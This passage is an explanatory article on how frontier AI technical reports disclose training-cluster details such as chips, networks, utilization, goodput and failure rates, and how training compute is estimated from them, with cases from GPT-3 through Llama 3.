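# What frontier model technical reports disclose about their training clusters

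## What a report can say about a training cluster, and how compute is worked out from it

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts text and other data well. The calculations run on accelerators, chips built for this work, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. A training cluster is the group of accelerators that work together on one training run, along with their network, storage and power supply. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months. Developers explain how they built a model and how it performs in a paper called a technical report. Some reports describe the training cluster in detail, while others disclose almost nothing about it.

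Outsiders want these facts mainly because they can use them to work out training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls training compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release, but adds that the link has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on computation at the time of use. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Authors use both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either quantity, so readers often have to work out the meaning from context.

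### Where the facts appear

Technical reports are usually the best source because the people who ran the training write them. Meta's Llama 3 report of July 2024 is still the fullest one for a large model. Developers also issue model cards or system cards, which cover a model's uses, tests and risks. These rarely describe the cluster, but a single line can be enough to estimate compute. For example, the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, worked out the compute of one image model from the 200,000 GPU-hours on its model card.

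Engineers also publish separate papers about infrastructure, which vary widely in how much they disclose. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) explains in detail how Google measures waste across its TPUs, but many of its results are speedups over a baseline for unnamed workloads, so it is little help in studying any particular model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is more concrete, covering 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers, with 55 days of monitoring data and 73 days of operating logs.

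When executives discuss a training cluster in a post or an interview, they usually talk about the size of the site. That size sets an upper limit on any training run there, but it doesn't show how much of the cluster a run used. Erben and colleagues note that a run may not use the full capacity.

### Chips, sites and links

The type of chip matters because it determines the peak speed, the fastest rate at which the chip could compute. For 16-bit numbers, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100. The peak also depends on the number format, which is easy to overlook. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia also advertises a sparsity feature that doubles the peak again by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in the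 model. One chip can therefore have peaks that differ by a factor of four, and using the wrong one may make the training compute estimate wrong by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes on how that research group fills its database of models, includes an example in which the developers of a medical model called MedBERT reported one week of training on one GPU but no number format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty.

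A count of chips can refer to what a developer installed, reserved or used. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that was pretrained on 6,144 GPUs. Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data. The team allocates 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and keeps the other eight as spares, which run lower-priority jobs until needed. The 6,144 GPUs in use therefore came from 96 racks, which hold 6,912 in total. The count rises to about 10,500 for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, but about 80% of the resources in that stage went to running the model to produce attempts, and only the rest to updating it.

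The number of sites shows whether the chips sat together or had to exchange results over long distances, but only if it counts the sites used for training. Beam's developers mention more than 20 clusters in four regions, but those clusters hosted the disposable software environments in which the model practised its tasks. They aren't evidence that the team spread the training itself over four regions.

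Figures for the interconnect, the links between accelerators, indicate how freely chips can share work without waiting for one another. Each GPU in a Beam rack can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with other GPUs in the rack, counting both directions, and 400 gigabits per second with GPUs in other racks. A byte is eight bits, so if the 400-gigabit figure counts one direction only, as network figures usually do, the links inside the rack are about 18 times as fast. The Reflection Team therefore arranged the work so that the heaviest exchanges stay within a rack.

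### Hours, utilization and goodput

Training duration also needs a definition, because it can include time when the cluster wasn't training the model. Beam's pretraining ran for 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was busy with something else. Other developers report only effective training time, which excludes overheads.

A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated for one hour, so a cluster's GPU-hours are its number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are allocated. This includes time when a GPU is idle because another has failed. GPU-hours on different chips can't usefully be added together, because an H100 does as much work in one hour as an A100 does in 3.2 hours at the same efficiency, based on the peaks above.

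The usual measure of that efficiency is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the formula, which for a whole cluster is:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. The word "needed" excludes recomputation, which means repeating some calculations to save memory. Epoch AI puts typical MFU for large runs at 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. MFU is easy to confuse with the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, which can stay high while MFU falls if the chip is busy moving data and doing little arithmetic. The European Commission uses the term "GPU utilisation" for the factor in its own formula that corresponds to MFU.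 MFU figures are seldom available. In one analysis of its database, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

MFU measures how well the chips are used while training is running. It doesn't measure how much of the time training was running, or how much of the work was kept. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a crash, they resume from the latest checkpoint and lose any training done since. Goodput accounts for this loss. The Reflection Team defines it as the share of elapsed time spent on steps that remain in the final training history.

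Confusing MFU with goodput can cause large errors in compute estimates. Beam's pretraining reached an MFU of 21% when running steadily and averaged 18% over all the steps it executed. Its goodput was 77%. Multiplying the full 21.9 days by 21% would overstate the lasting work by about half, since the right factor is nearer 0.18 × 0.77, or 14%. The division between the two measures also depends partly on how a team counts slow periods. After each restart, Beam's cluster took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal MFU, and the team counted that slowdown against average MFU, not goodput.

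Other engineers draw the lines elsewhere:

- *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) takes goodput as the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful steps, and a run that carries on with some of its chips missing scores lower.
- *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) has a near-equivalent under another name, the share of elapsed time in which a system consumes new training data.
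- Google's version in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* multiplies three parts: how often a job has all its chips, how much of that time produces saved progress, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. The third part overlaps heavily with MFU, so a Google figure of this kind would look poor beside Beam's 77% even if the two clusters ran equally well.

A failure count means little without the number of chips and days it covers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* states that, for a fixed failure rate per chip, a cluster's time between failures equals that of one chip divided by the number of chips. Erben and colleagues put the interval at roughly 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which works out to one failure per GPU in nearly six years.

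Energy figures depend on which equipment the developer counts. To estimate a cluster's power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, then by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads of a data center in 2025. An H100 rated at 700 watts therefore accounts for almost 1.4 kilowatts, and a figure for the chips alone is about half the figure for the whole data center. The estimate is of peak draw, so multiplying it by the length of a run gives an upper estimate of the energy used.

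### Two ways to count the operations

The hardware method starts from the cluster:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × MFU

The architecture method ignores the cluster and starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass involves two calculations at each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the error to pass back to the previous layer, and that each takes about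 as much compute as a forward pass. Together, the two passes take 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, so the formula counts only active parameters, the ones used to process each token. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion per token. Putting the total into the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 21.

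The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. For most large models the omission makes little difference. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed count for the largest Llama 3.1 model and found a difference of about 6%. Authors also disagree on whether to count the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) tried three conventions on the same training runs, and the fitted exponent for how quickly models improve with compute ranged from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the convention.

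The better method depends on who needs the estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, since it does not require developers to reveal architecture and data. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement.

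Where a report has enough detail for both methods, each can serve as a check on the other. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two differed by at most a factor of two, even with some inputs guessed. The check isn't fully independent, though, because developers calculate MFU from tokens per second and FLOP per token. When that definition is substituted into the hardware formula, the chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving tokens multiplied by FLOP per token, which is the architecture method again. Agreement therefore shows that the hours, speed and token count are consistent, but not that 6 was the right multiplier. An independent test would need a utilization figure from another source, and that figure is usually an assumption.

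### A worked example: EngGPT2

Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe a small model from the Italian company Engineering Group, with 16 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active. They published their arithmetic to show that the model falls far below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes a model to pose systemic risk. Pretraining took about 235,000 hours on A100 GPUs at an average MFU of 21%, and they assumed the 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s:

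235,000 × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

The later phases add little.

| Phase | GPU-hours | Average MFU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | about 250,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

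If the developers had left out the GPU-hours, a reader would have had to estimate them from "approximately 23 days" and a maximum of 512 GPUs. Multiplying these gives 283,000 GPU-hours, which is a fifth too many because the first stage, of about eight days, used only 256 GPUs. Correcting for this gives about 233,000.

A missing MFU would have caused a larger error in the compute estimate. The image model in the European Commission's guidelines also trained on A100s, for 200,000 GPU-hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and estimated about 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly twice EngGPT2's pretraining compute even though the image model used fewer GPU-hours.

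For EngGPT2, with 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, the architecture method gives 6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 2.5 × 10¹² = 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth below the hardware result. Attention probably explains most of the gap. The version of MFU that Google introduced with its PaLM model, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* reproduces, adds 12 × layers × hidden size × sequence length FLOP per token for attention. Ciarfaglia and colleagues list 24 layers, a hidden size (the width of the model's internal representation) of 2,880 and sequences of 4,096 tokens. This adds 3.4 billion FLOP per token to the simple formula's 18 billion and raises the estimate to about 5.3 × 10²², within 4% of the hardware figure. Without those three numbers, a reader could not tell whether the gap came from a wrong token count, idle GPUs or a different convention.

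## 2020 to 2023: from published hardware to GPT-4's refusal

Between 2020 and early 2023, developers of large language models usually published some details about their training hardware, but which details they published varied. The disclosures for GPT-3 and PaLM, two of the largest models of the period, differed widely.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and put its training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The only details it gives about the cluster are that training used V100s, an Nvidia GPU older than the A100, on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". It omits the number of GPUs, the length of the run and the utilization.

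Brown and colleagues could give a total for training compute without these facts because they used the architecture method, multiplying 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens and by 6. They ignored attention, which they expected to take less than 10% of the compute. They also expressed the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Almost any cluster is compatible with a total like this. One sustaining 100 petaflop/s would have needed 36 days, and one a tenth as fast would have needed a year.

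In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that the training cluster had 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods, Google's large groups of closely linked TPUs. According to the paper, the two pods processed different data at the same time (data parallelism), and within each pod Google also split the model itself across chips (model parallelism).

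By then, enough developers published chip counts for Narang and Chowdhery to compare PaLM with other models by cluster size. Google had trained two earlier models, GLaM and LaMDA, on a single TPU v3 pod each. Gopher had used up to 4,096 TPU v3 chips, and Megatron-Turing NLG 2,240 A100s. Narang and Chowdhery also reported 57.8% "hardware FLOPs utilization", the highest yet for a language model at that scale. This measure includes recomputation, which MFU excludes, so it is higher than MFU whenever the chips repeat any work. Using 57.8% in place of MFU in the hardware formula would overestimate the training compute.

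PaLM's announcement doesn't give its total training compute, but it can be estimated from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. CNBC later reported that PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, which puts the total at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's.

### Runs that outsiders could check

Meta's AI researchers built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and to share with other researchers. They trained it on 992 A100s and published their code and a logbook of the run (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022, *OPT*). They wrote that earlier publications generally omitted such day-to-day details, probably because developers had made changes mid-run and lacked the resources to test the effect of each one. Even developers who disclosed how many chips they used had said little about problems with those chips.

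Over two months of training OPT, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 servers. Zhang and colleagues estimated over 70 automatic restarts as well. For a manual restart, the team paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. Training also became unstable at times, and the model's errors suddenly grew. The team then went back to an earlier checkpoint, which threw away work the hardware had done correctly, and continued with smaller adjustments to the parameters.

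OPT's GPUs reached a top speed of 147 trillion FLOP/s each, or 47% of the A100's peak. Meta planned the training schedule for 300 billion tokens. If the run covered all of them, the architecture method gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 992 GPUs could complete in 25 days at that top speed. Meta's later LLaMA paper assumes 34 days, citing OPT's logs. A reader who knew only that the run lasted two months and multiplied that time by the top speed would get more than twice the architecture method's result.

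BLOOM was a model of similar size from BigScience, a non-profit research collaboration that trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. *BLOOM* (2022) contains an unusually full hardware section:

- The cluster had 48 servers with eight A100s each, so 384 GPUs, and four more servers in reserve.
- Four links of 100 gigabits per second connected each server to the rest, and Nvidia's faster NVLink connected the GPUs inside it.
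- Training took about 3.5 months and 1,082,990 compute hours.
- One or two GPUs failed each week. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours and switched to reserve servers automatically, so the failures cost little time. A software bug and a lack of disk space caused stoppages of 5 to 10 hours.

The published total of 1,082,990 hours probably includes the 32 GPUs held in reserve. Dividing it by the 384 GPUs used for training gives 117 days, or nearly four months. Dividing it by all 416 GPUs gives 108 days, just over the reported 3.5 months.

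BLOOM's efficiency figure is easier to misuse because it is a best speed, which is a poor substitute for the average even when reported correctly. BigScience reached 156 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in its fastest configuration, exactly half the A100's peak. Multiplying that speed by all the compute hours gives 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but the architecture method, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens, gives only 3.9 × 10²³. Idle spares, stoppages and slower periods would widen the gap, as would any recomputation counted in the 156 trillion. For the two methods to agree, the GPUs must have averaged about 99 trillion FLOP/s of useful work over all the hours, or 32% of peak.

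In February 2023, a month before GPT-4, Meta released LLaMA, a family of four models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, gave the speed of the largest, with 65 billion parameters, as about 380 tokens per second per GPU on 2,048 A100s. At that speed, 1.4 trillion tokens take about 21 days. They did not state an MFU, but a reader can work one out:

380 × 6 × 65.2 × 10⁹ ÷ (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 48%

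The paper also lists 1,022,362 GPU-hours for this model. Dividing the training tokens by the per-GPU speed gives the same figure to within 0.1%. The total therefore excludes time lost to restarts, and the team either calculated it from the speed or counted only productive time. The cluster may have been busy for longer than 21 days.

The failure rates of OPT and BLOOM can also be compared, because the chip count and time period are known for both. OPT's cluster restarted at least once for every 600 days of GPU time, while BLOOM's lost a GPU once for every 1,300 to 2,700 days. OPT's rate looks two to five times as high, but part of the difference may be because Zhang and colleagues counted restarts after any hardware failure and BigScience counted failed GPUs.

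All three developers disclosed how much computing went into experiments and failed attempts, which a total for the finished model leaves out. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing LLaMA used 2,638 megawatt-hours, including 777 (29%) for the final runs of the four models. BigScience attributed about 37% of its computing emissions to BLOOM's final run. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT's total emissions were roughly twice those of the final run once they included tests and downtime.

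The energy figures need to be read as carefully as the hours. BigScience reported 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM, which equals the compute hours multiplied by 400 watts, the rated power of the chip alone. Touvron and colleagues reported 475 megawatt-hours for the same run because they added 10% for data center overhead.

### GPT-4: the refusal

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states in a short section on scope that it omits the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, and similar details. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

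OpenAI applied these two reasons to the whole list. It didn't explain how either applies to the number of chips as opposed to the training method, and it is debatable whether they hold for hardware. The details it did disclose would fit most language models of the time. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design, which OpenAI pretrained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback.

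Because OpenAI withheld the details on this list, GPT-4's training compute can't be calculated from either its hardware or its architecture. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues left out most of what the hardware method needs, but they published the parameter and token counts used in the architecture method.

OpenAI did plan to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It didn't name the third parties or say which details they would receive or when.

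### What the scaling plots show

The same report has two charts with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI used them to support one of its main technical claims, that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Such predictions would help any developer, because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings.

The first prediction concerned loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The company trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted this curve to their results:

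L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls towards a floor of c as compute grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a test in which models write short computer programs. OpenAI based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered them before GPT-4's training ended. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reported that predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

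To check predictions like these, a reader needs to know how much more compute GPT-4 used than the smaller models, but not how much any of them used. OpenAI therefore divided every value on the axis by GPT-4's total, so that GPT-4 sits at 1. If x is a model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and C₄ is GPT-4's total, the curve becomes:

L = (aC₄ᵇ)xᵇ + c

Dividing compute by GPT-4's total, C₄, changes the constant in front of the fitted curve but leaves the exponent and the floor the same. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. The chart can therefore show that the curve fitted to the small models runs through GPT-4's result, but it would look the same for any value of C₄. A model at one ten-thousandth on the axis might have used 10²⁰ FLOP, which would put GPT-4 at 10²⁴, or 10²¹, which would put it at 10²⁵. An absolute figure for any one of the small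 models would have revealed GPT-4's total, but OpenAI gave none.

Some readers tried to estimate what OpenAI had withheld. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written within weeks of the release, says the GPT-4 report "lacks almost all of the details" needed to understand the model's architecture. It combines OpenAI's chart with the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The resulting model would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Because that seemed implausible, the paper redoes the calculation for a mixture-of-experts design, using Google's Switch Transformer as a guide, and arrives at about 2 trillion tokens and 1.1 trillion parameters. Changing one assumption cut the token count by a factor of 14, so the chart did very little to narrow the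 estimate. Figures for GPT-4's cluster later leaked, but OpenAI's report contains nothing to check them against.

### After GPT-4

After OpenAI withheld GPT-4's hardware details, Meta continued to publish its own with the release of Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) names Meta's Research Super Cluster and its internal production clusters, both with A100s and network connections of 200 gigabits per second. It reports a total of 3.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining and gives the hours for each model size, including 184,320 for the smallest model and more than a million for the one with 34 billion parameters.

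Google disclosed less about PaLM 2 than it had about PaLM. In a blog post about PaLM a year earlier, it had given the model's chip count, layout and efficiency. When Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, it gave no parameter count. The only technical details TechCrunch could report were that Google had used TPU v4 chips and JAX, its software for running calculations on accelerators. TechCrunch compared Google's reticence to OpenAI's.

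Google said that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model but used more training compute. CNBC then saw internal documents that put the training data at 3.6 trillion tokens, a figure that Google had been unwilling to publish and that outsiders needed to estimate the compute. If it applies to the largest model, the training compute was between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of nearly a factor of five. With that many tokens, a model needs at least 117 billion parameters to exceed PaLM's compute, which is the lower limit, and stays below the upper limit if it has fewer than PaLM's 540 billion parameters.

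Anthropic documented its Claude models in model cards. Its *Model reporting and information sharing* describes model cards as a way to share a model's purpose, limitations, training data and performance, but doesn't include training hardware or compute in that list. It points to the Claude 2 card as an example of the company's approach.

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the model card published in March 2024, gives few details about hardware. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the models on hardware from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, using the software frameworks PyTorch, JAX and Triton. Both cloud companies rent out several kinds of accelerator, so naming them doesn't identify the chips. Developers often use JAX with TPUs and Triton with GPUs, which suggests a mixture, but doesn't show which chips trained which model. The card's section on the training process covers methods,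 such as learning from human feedback, but omits the number of chips and the length of training.

Google's *Gemini* (2023), released in December with Gemini 1.0, describes the training infrastructure in detail but omits almost every number an outsider would need to estimate compute. Google trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, on "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators" in several data centers. It grouped the chips in SuperPods of 4,096, each with an optical switch that can rearrange the connections between blocks of 64 chips in about 10 seconds. Google kept a few blocks in each SuperPod in reserve to replace failed ones and allow maintenance.

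Spreading one training run over several sites was unusual, and Google explained how it worked. The chips within each SuperPod split the model, which requires constant communication. Each SuperPod processed different data, and they combined their results over Google's network, which was fast enough to keep the sites synchronized.

The description implies a minimum of two SuperPods, the fewest that could span more than one data center. Together they hold 8,192 chips including spares, a third more than PaLM used. The section implies no maximum, although Google did call the run a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2. Google gave parameter counts only for Gemini Nano, the small versions for phones and other devices.

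The most precise figure is for goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new steps. Google reported that it rose from 85% to 97% for the largest job, even though larger clusters break down more often. Relying on checkpoints in storage would have been too slow at that scale, so Google kept several copies of the model's current state in the chips' memory. After a failure, the affected machines copied the state from an intact replica and resumed training.

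Google also expected silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without an error message, to affect training every week or two. Engineers looked for faulty chips by repeating calculations and checking that the results matched, and by testing idle machines.

The goodput and corruption figures are useful to other engineers but hardly help with estimating training compute. Using the 97% goodput in that calculation requires the training duration, which Google did not give for Ultra. The corruption rate would indicate the size of the cluster if Google had also published the rate per chip. Google wrote that it used a published method to choose the number of tokens for its largest models, but it did not give the number.

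### Which facts each developer gave

In the last column, the figure for GPT-3 is the developer's own. The approximate ones come from the architecture method.

| Model and date | Accelerators | Number | Duration | Efficiency | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | V100 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (announcement), April 2022 | TPU v4 | 6,144 | Not given | 57.8% hardware FLOPs utilization | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
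| OPT-175B, May 2022 | A100 | 992 | Two months, with interruptions | Up to 147 trillion FLOP/s per GPU | About 3.2 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM, November 2022 | A100 | 384, plus 32 spares | 3.5 months; 1.08 million hours | Up to 156 trillion FLOP/s per GPU | About 3.9 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA 65B, February 2023 | A100 | 2,048 | 21 days; 1.02 million GPU-hours | 380 tokens per second per GPU | About 5.5 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Only relative to smaller models |
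| PaLM 2, May 2023 | TPU v4 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Only "more than PaLM" |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | TPU v4 | Not given; several data centers | Not given | Goodput of 97% | Not given |
| Claude 3, March 2024 | Cloud providers only | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

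## July 2024: what the Llama 3 report disclosed

Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on July 23, 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) disclosed much of what OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4 sixteen months earlier: the type and number of chips, the network between them, how efficiently the chips ran and how often they failed. It also gave the training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times that of the largest Llama 2 model. The other detailed report from 2024 is DeepSeek-V3's, published in December. Meta later gave much less detail about Llama 4.

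### Chips, network and storage

Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s, with eight in each server. These GPUs were part of a cluster of 24,576, so the run used at most two-thirds of it. Meta (2024) had announced two clusters of this size in March, which differed mainly in their networks.

Both networks let a machine read and write another machine's memory directly, without involving its processor at each step. One cluster used InfiniBand, a specialized network from Nvidia, and the other used RoCE, which runs over Ethernet, the ordinary standard for data centers. Each link in both clusters carried 400 gigabits per second. Meta (2024) explained in June that both choices carried risk. The company's largest RoCE cluster until then had only about 4,000 GPUs. It had built InfiniBand clusters with 16,000 GPUs, but these were for research and weren't well integrated with its production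 systems. It therefore built one of each to learn from both, and trained the 405B model on the RoCE cluster.

The RoCE network has three layers. In the bottom layer, a switch in each rack connects 16 GPUs in two servers. In the middle layer, more switches join 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, with enough capacity for all of them to communicate at full speed. The top layer joins eight pods in the same building into the whole cluster, but it has only a seventh of the capacity needed for full speed. If every GPU sent data to another pod at once, each would get about 57 gigabits per second instead of 400. A run on 16,384 GPUs needs at least six pods, so the engineers had to plan which data would cross this slower layer.

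The Llama Team also had to keep network traffic from piling up. Training produces a few very large streams of data, and standard Ethernet methods can send several of them down the same path while other paths stay empty. The team split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams and changed how the switches assign streams to paths. According to Meta's March announcement, communication on a large cluster in its tests varied between 10% and 90% of the ideal rate before tuning and stayed above 90% afterward.

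The team had 240 petabytes of storage on 7,500 servers, which could handle 2 terabytes per second steadily and 7 at peak. Checkpoints put the heaviest load on it because thousands of GPUs saved their state at the same moment. Each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes. Even if all 16,384 GPUs had saved the maximum, the 66 terabytes would have taken about 9 seconds at peak speed, or 33 at the steady rate. Shorter pauses let engineers save more often and lose less work after a crash.

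### Four ways to divide the work

The model was far too large for one GPU. Meta engineers, in @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), put the memory needed for the model and its intermediate results at more than 700 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The team divided the work in four ways:

- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer among several GPUs.
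- Context parallelism splits a long text into segments.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, which pass their results along.
- Data parallelism gives different texts to different groups of GPUs, each group holding the whole model.

For most of the run, eight GPUs shared each layer and the pipeline had 16 stages, so 128 GPUs held one copy of the model. At full size, the run used 128 copies, or 16,384 GPUs.

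*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from Meta, explains that the order of the four methods depends on how often GPUs must communicate and whether they can keep calculating meanwhile. Tensor parallelism needs four exchanges in every layer, and the GPUs have to wait for each one, so Meta kept it inside a server, on Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. Context parallelism comes next, with one exchange per layer among a whole group. Pipeline parallelism follows, passing data only between pairs of GPUs. Data parallelism needs one exchange per training step, and most of it can happen in the background, so it could cross the slow links between pods.

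The team could have avoided the complexity of a pipeline by having GPUs fetch parameters from each other over the network as needed, but Chu and colleagues' arithmetic shows that the network would have been too slow by a factor of more than two at the chip's peak speed. A parameter takes 2 bytes to send and produces 2 FLOP of work per token in the forward pass, so with one sequence of 8,192 tokens, each byte sent supports about 8,200 FLOP. An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP per second and its network link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so running at peak speed would require about 19,800 FLOP of work per byte.

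The cluster affected the model's design. The first and last stages of the pipeline do extra work, turning tokens into numbers and back. To balance the load, Chu and colleagues removed one layer from each, leaving the model with 126 layers instead of the planned 128.

### Efficiency by configuration

The Llama Team reported MFU for three configurations of the 405B run, all with about 16 million tokens per training step:

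| GPUs | Sequence length (tokens) | Tensor × context × pipeline × data | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 8 × 1 × 16 × 64 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 8 × 1 × 16 × 128 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 × 16 × 16 × 8 | 380 | 38% |

Doubling the number of GPUs made training only about 1.86 times as fast, mainly because later pipeline stages sat idle until the first sequences reached them. The number of tokens per step stayed fixed, so each copy of the model had 32 sequences to process on the smaller cluster but only 16 on the larger one, which left less work to offset the idle time. Chu and colleagues measured idle time equal to 5% of computing time on the smaller cluster and 12% on the larger one.

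Training on long texts also left GPUs waiting for the slowest one. Llama 3 does not compute attention between unrelated documents that share a sequence, so some GPUs get much less attention work than others. In one long-text test on about 8,000 GPUs, the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest.

A rate of about 40% was ordinary for a well-tuned language model on this hardware. In lecture slides, Narayanan gives 41% for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 H100s. Rates are lower for other kinds of model, such as Meta's advertising recommendation model, for which Meta (2026) reports 20–25% after doubling its efficiency in a year. An outsider who assumed 40% for any large Meta training job could be wrong by a factor of two.

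### 54 days of interruptions

The Llama 3 run was synchronous, meaning that all the GPUs had to finish each step together, and a single failure could stop the whole job. Over one 54-day period, the Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
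| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server hardware | 21 | 5% |
| Unexplained communication timeouts | 7 | 2% |
| Other dependencies | 2 | Under 1% |

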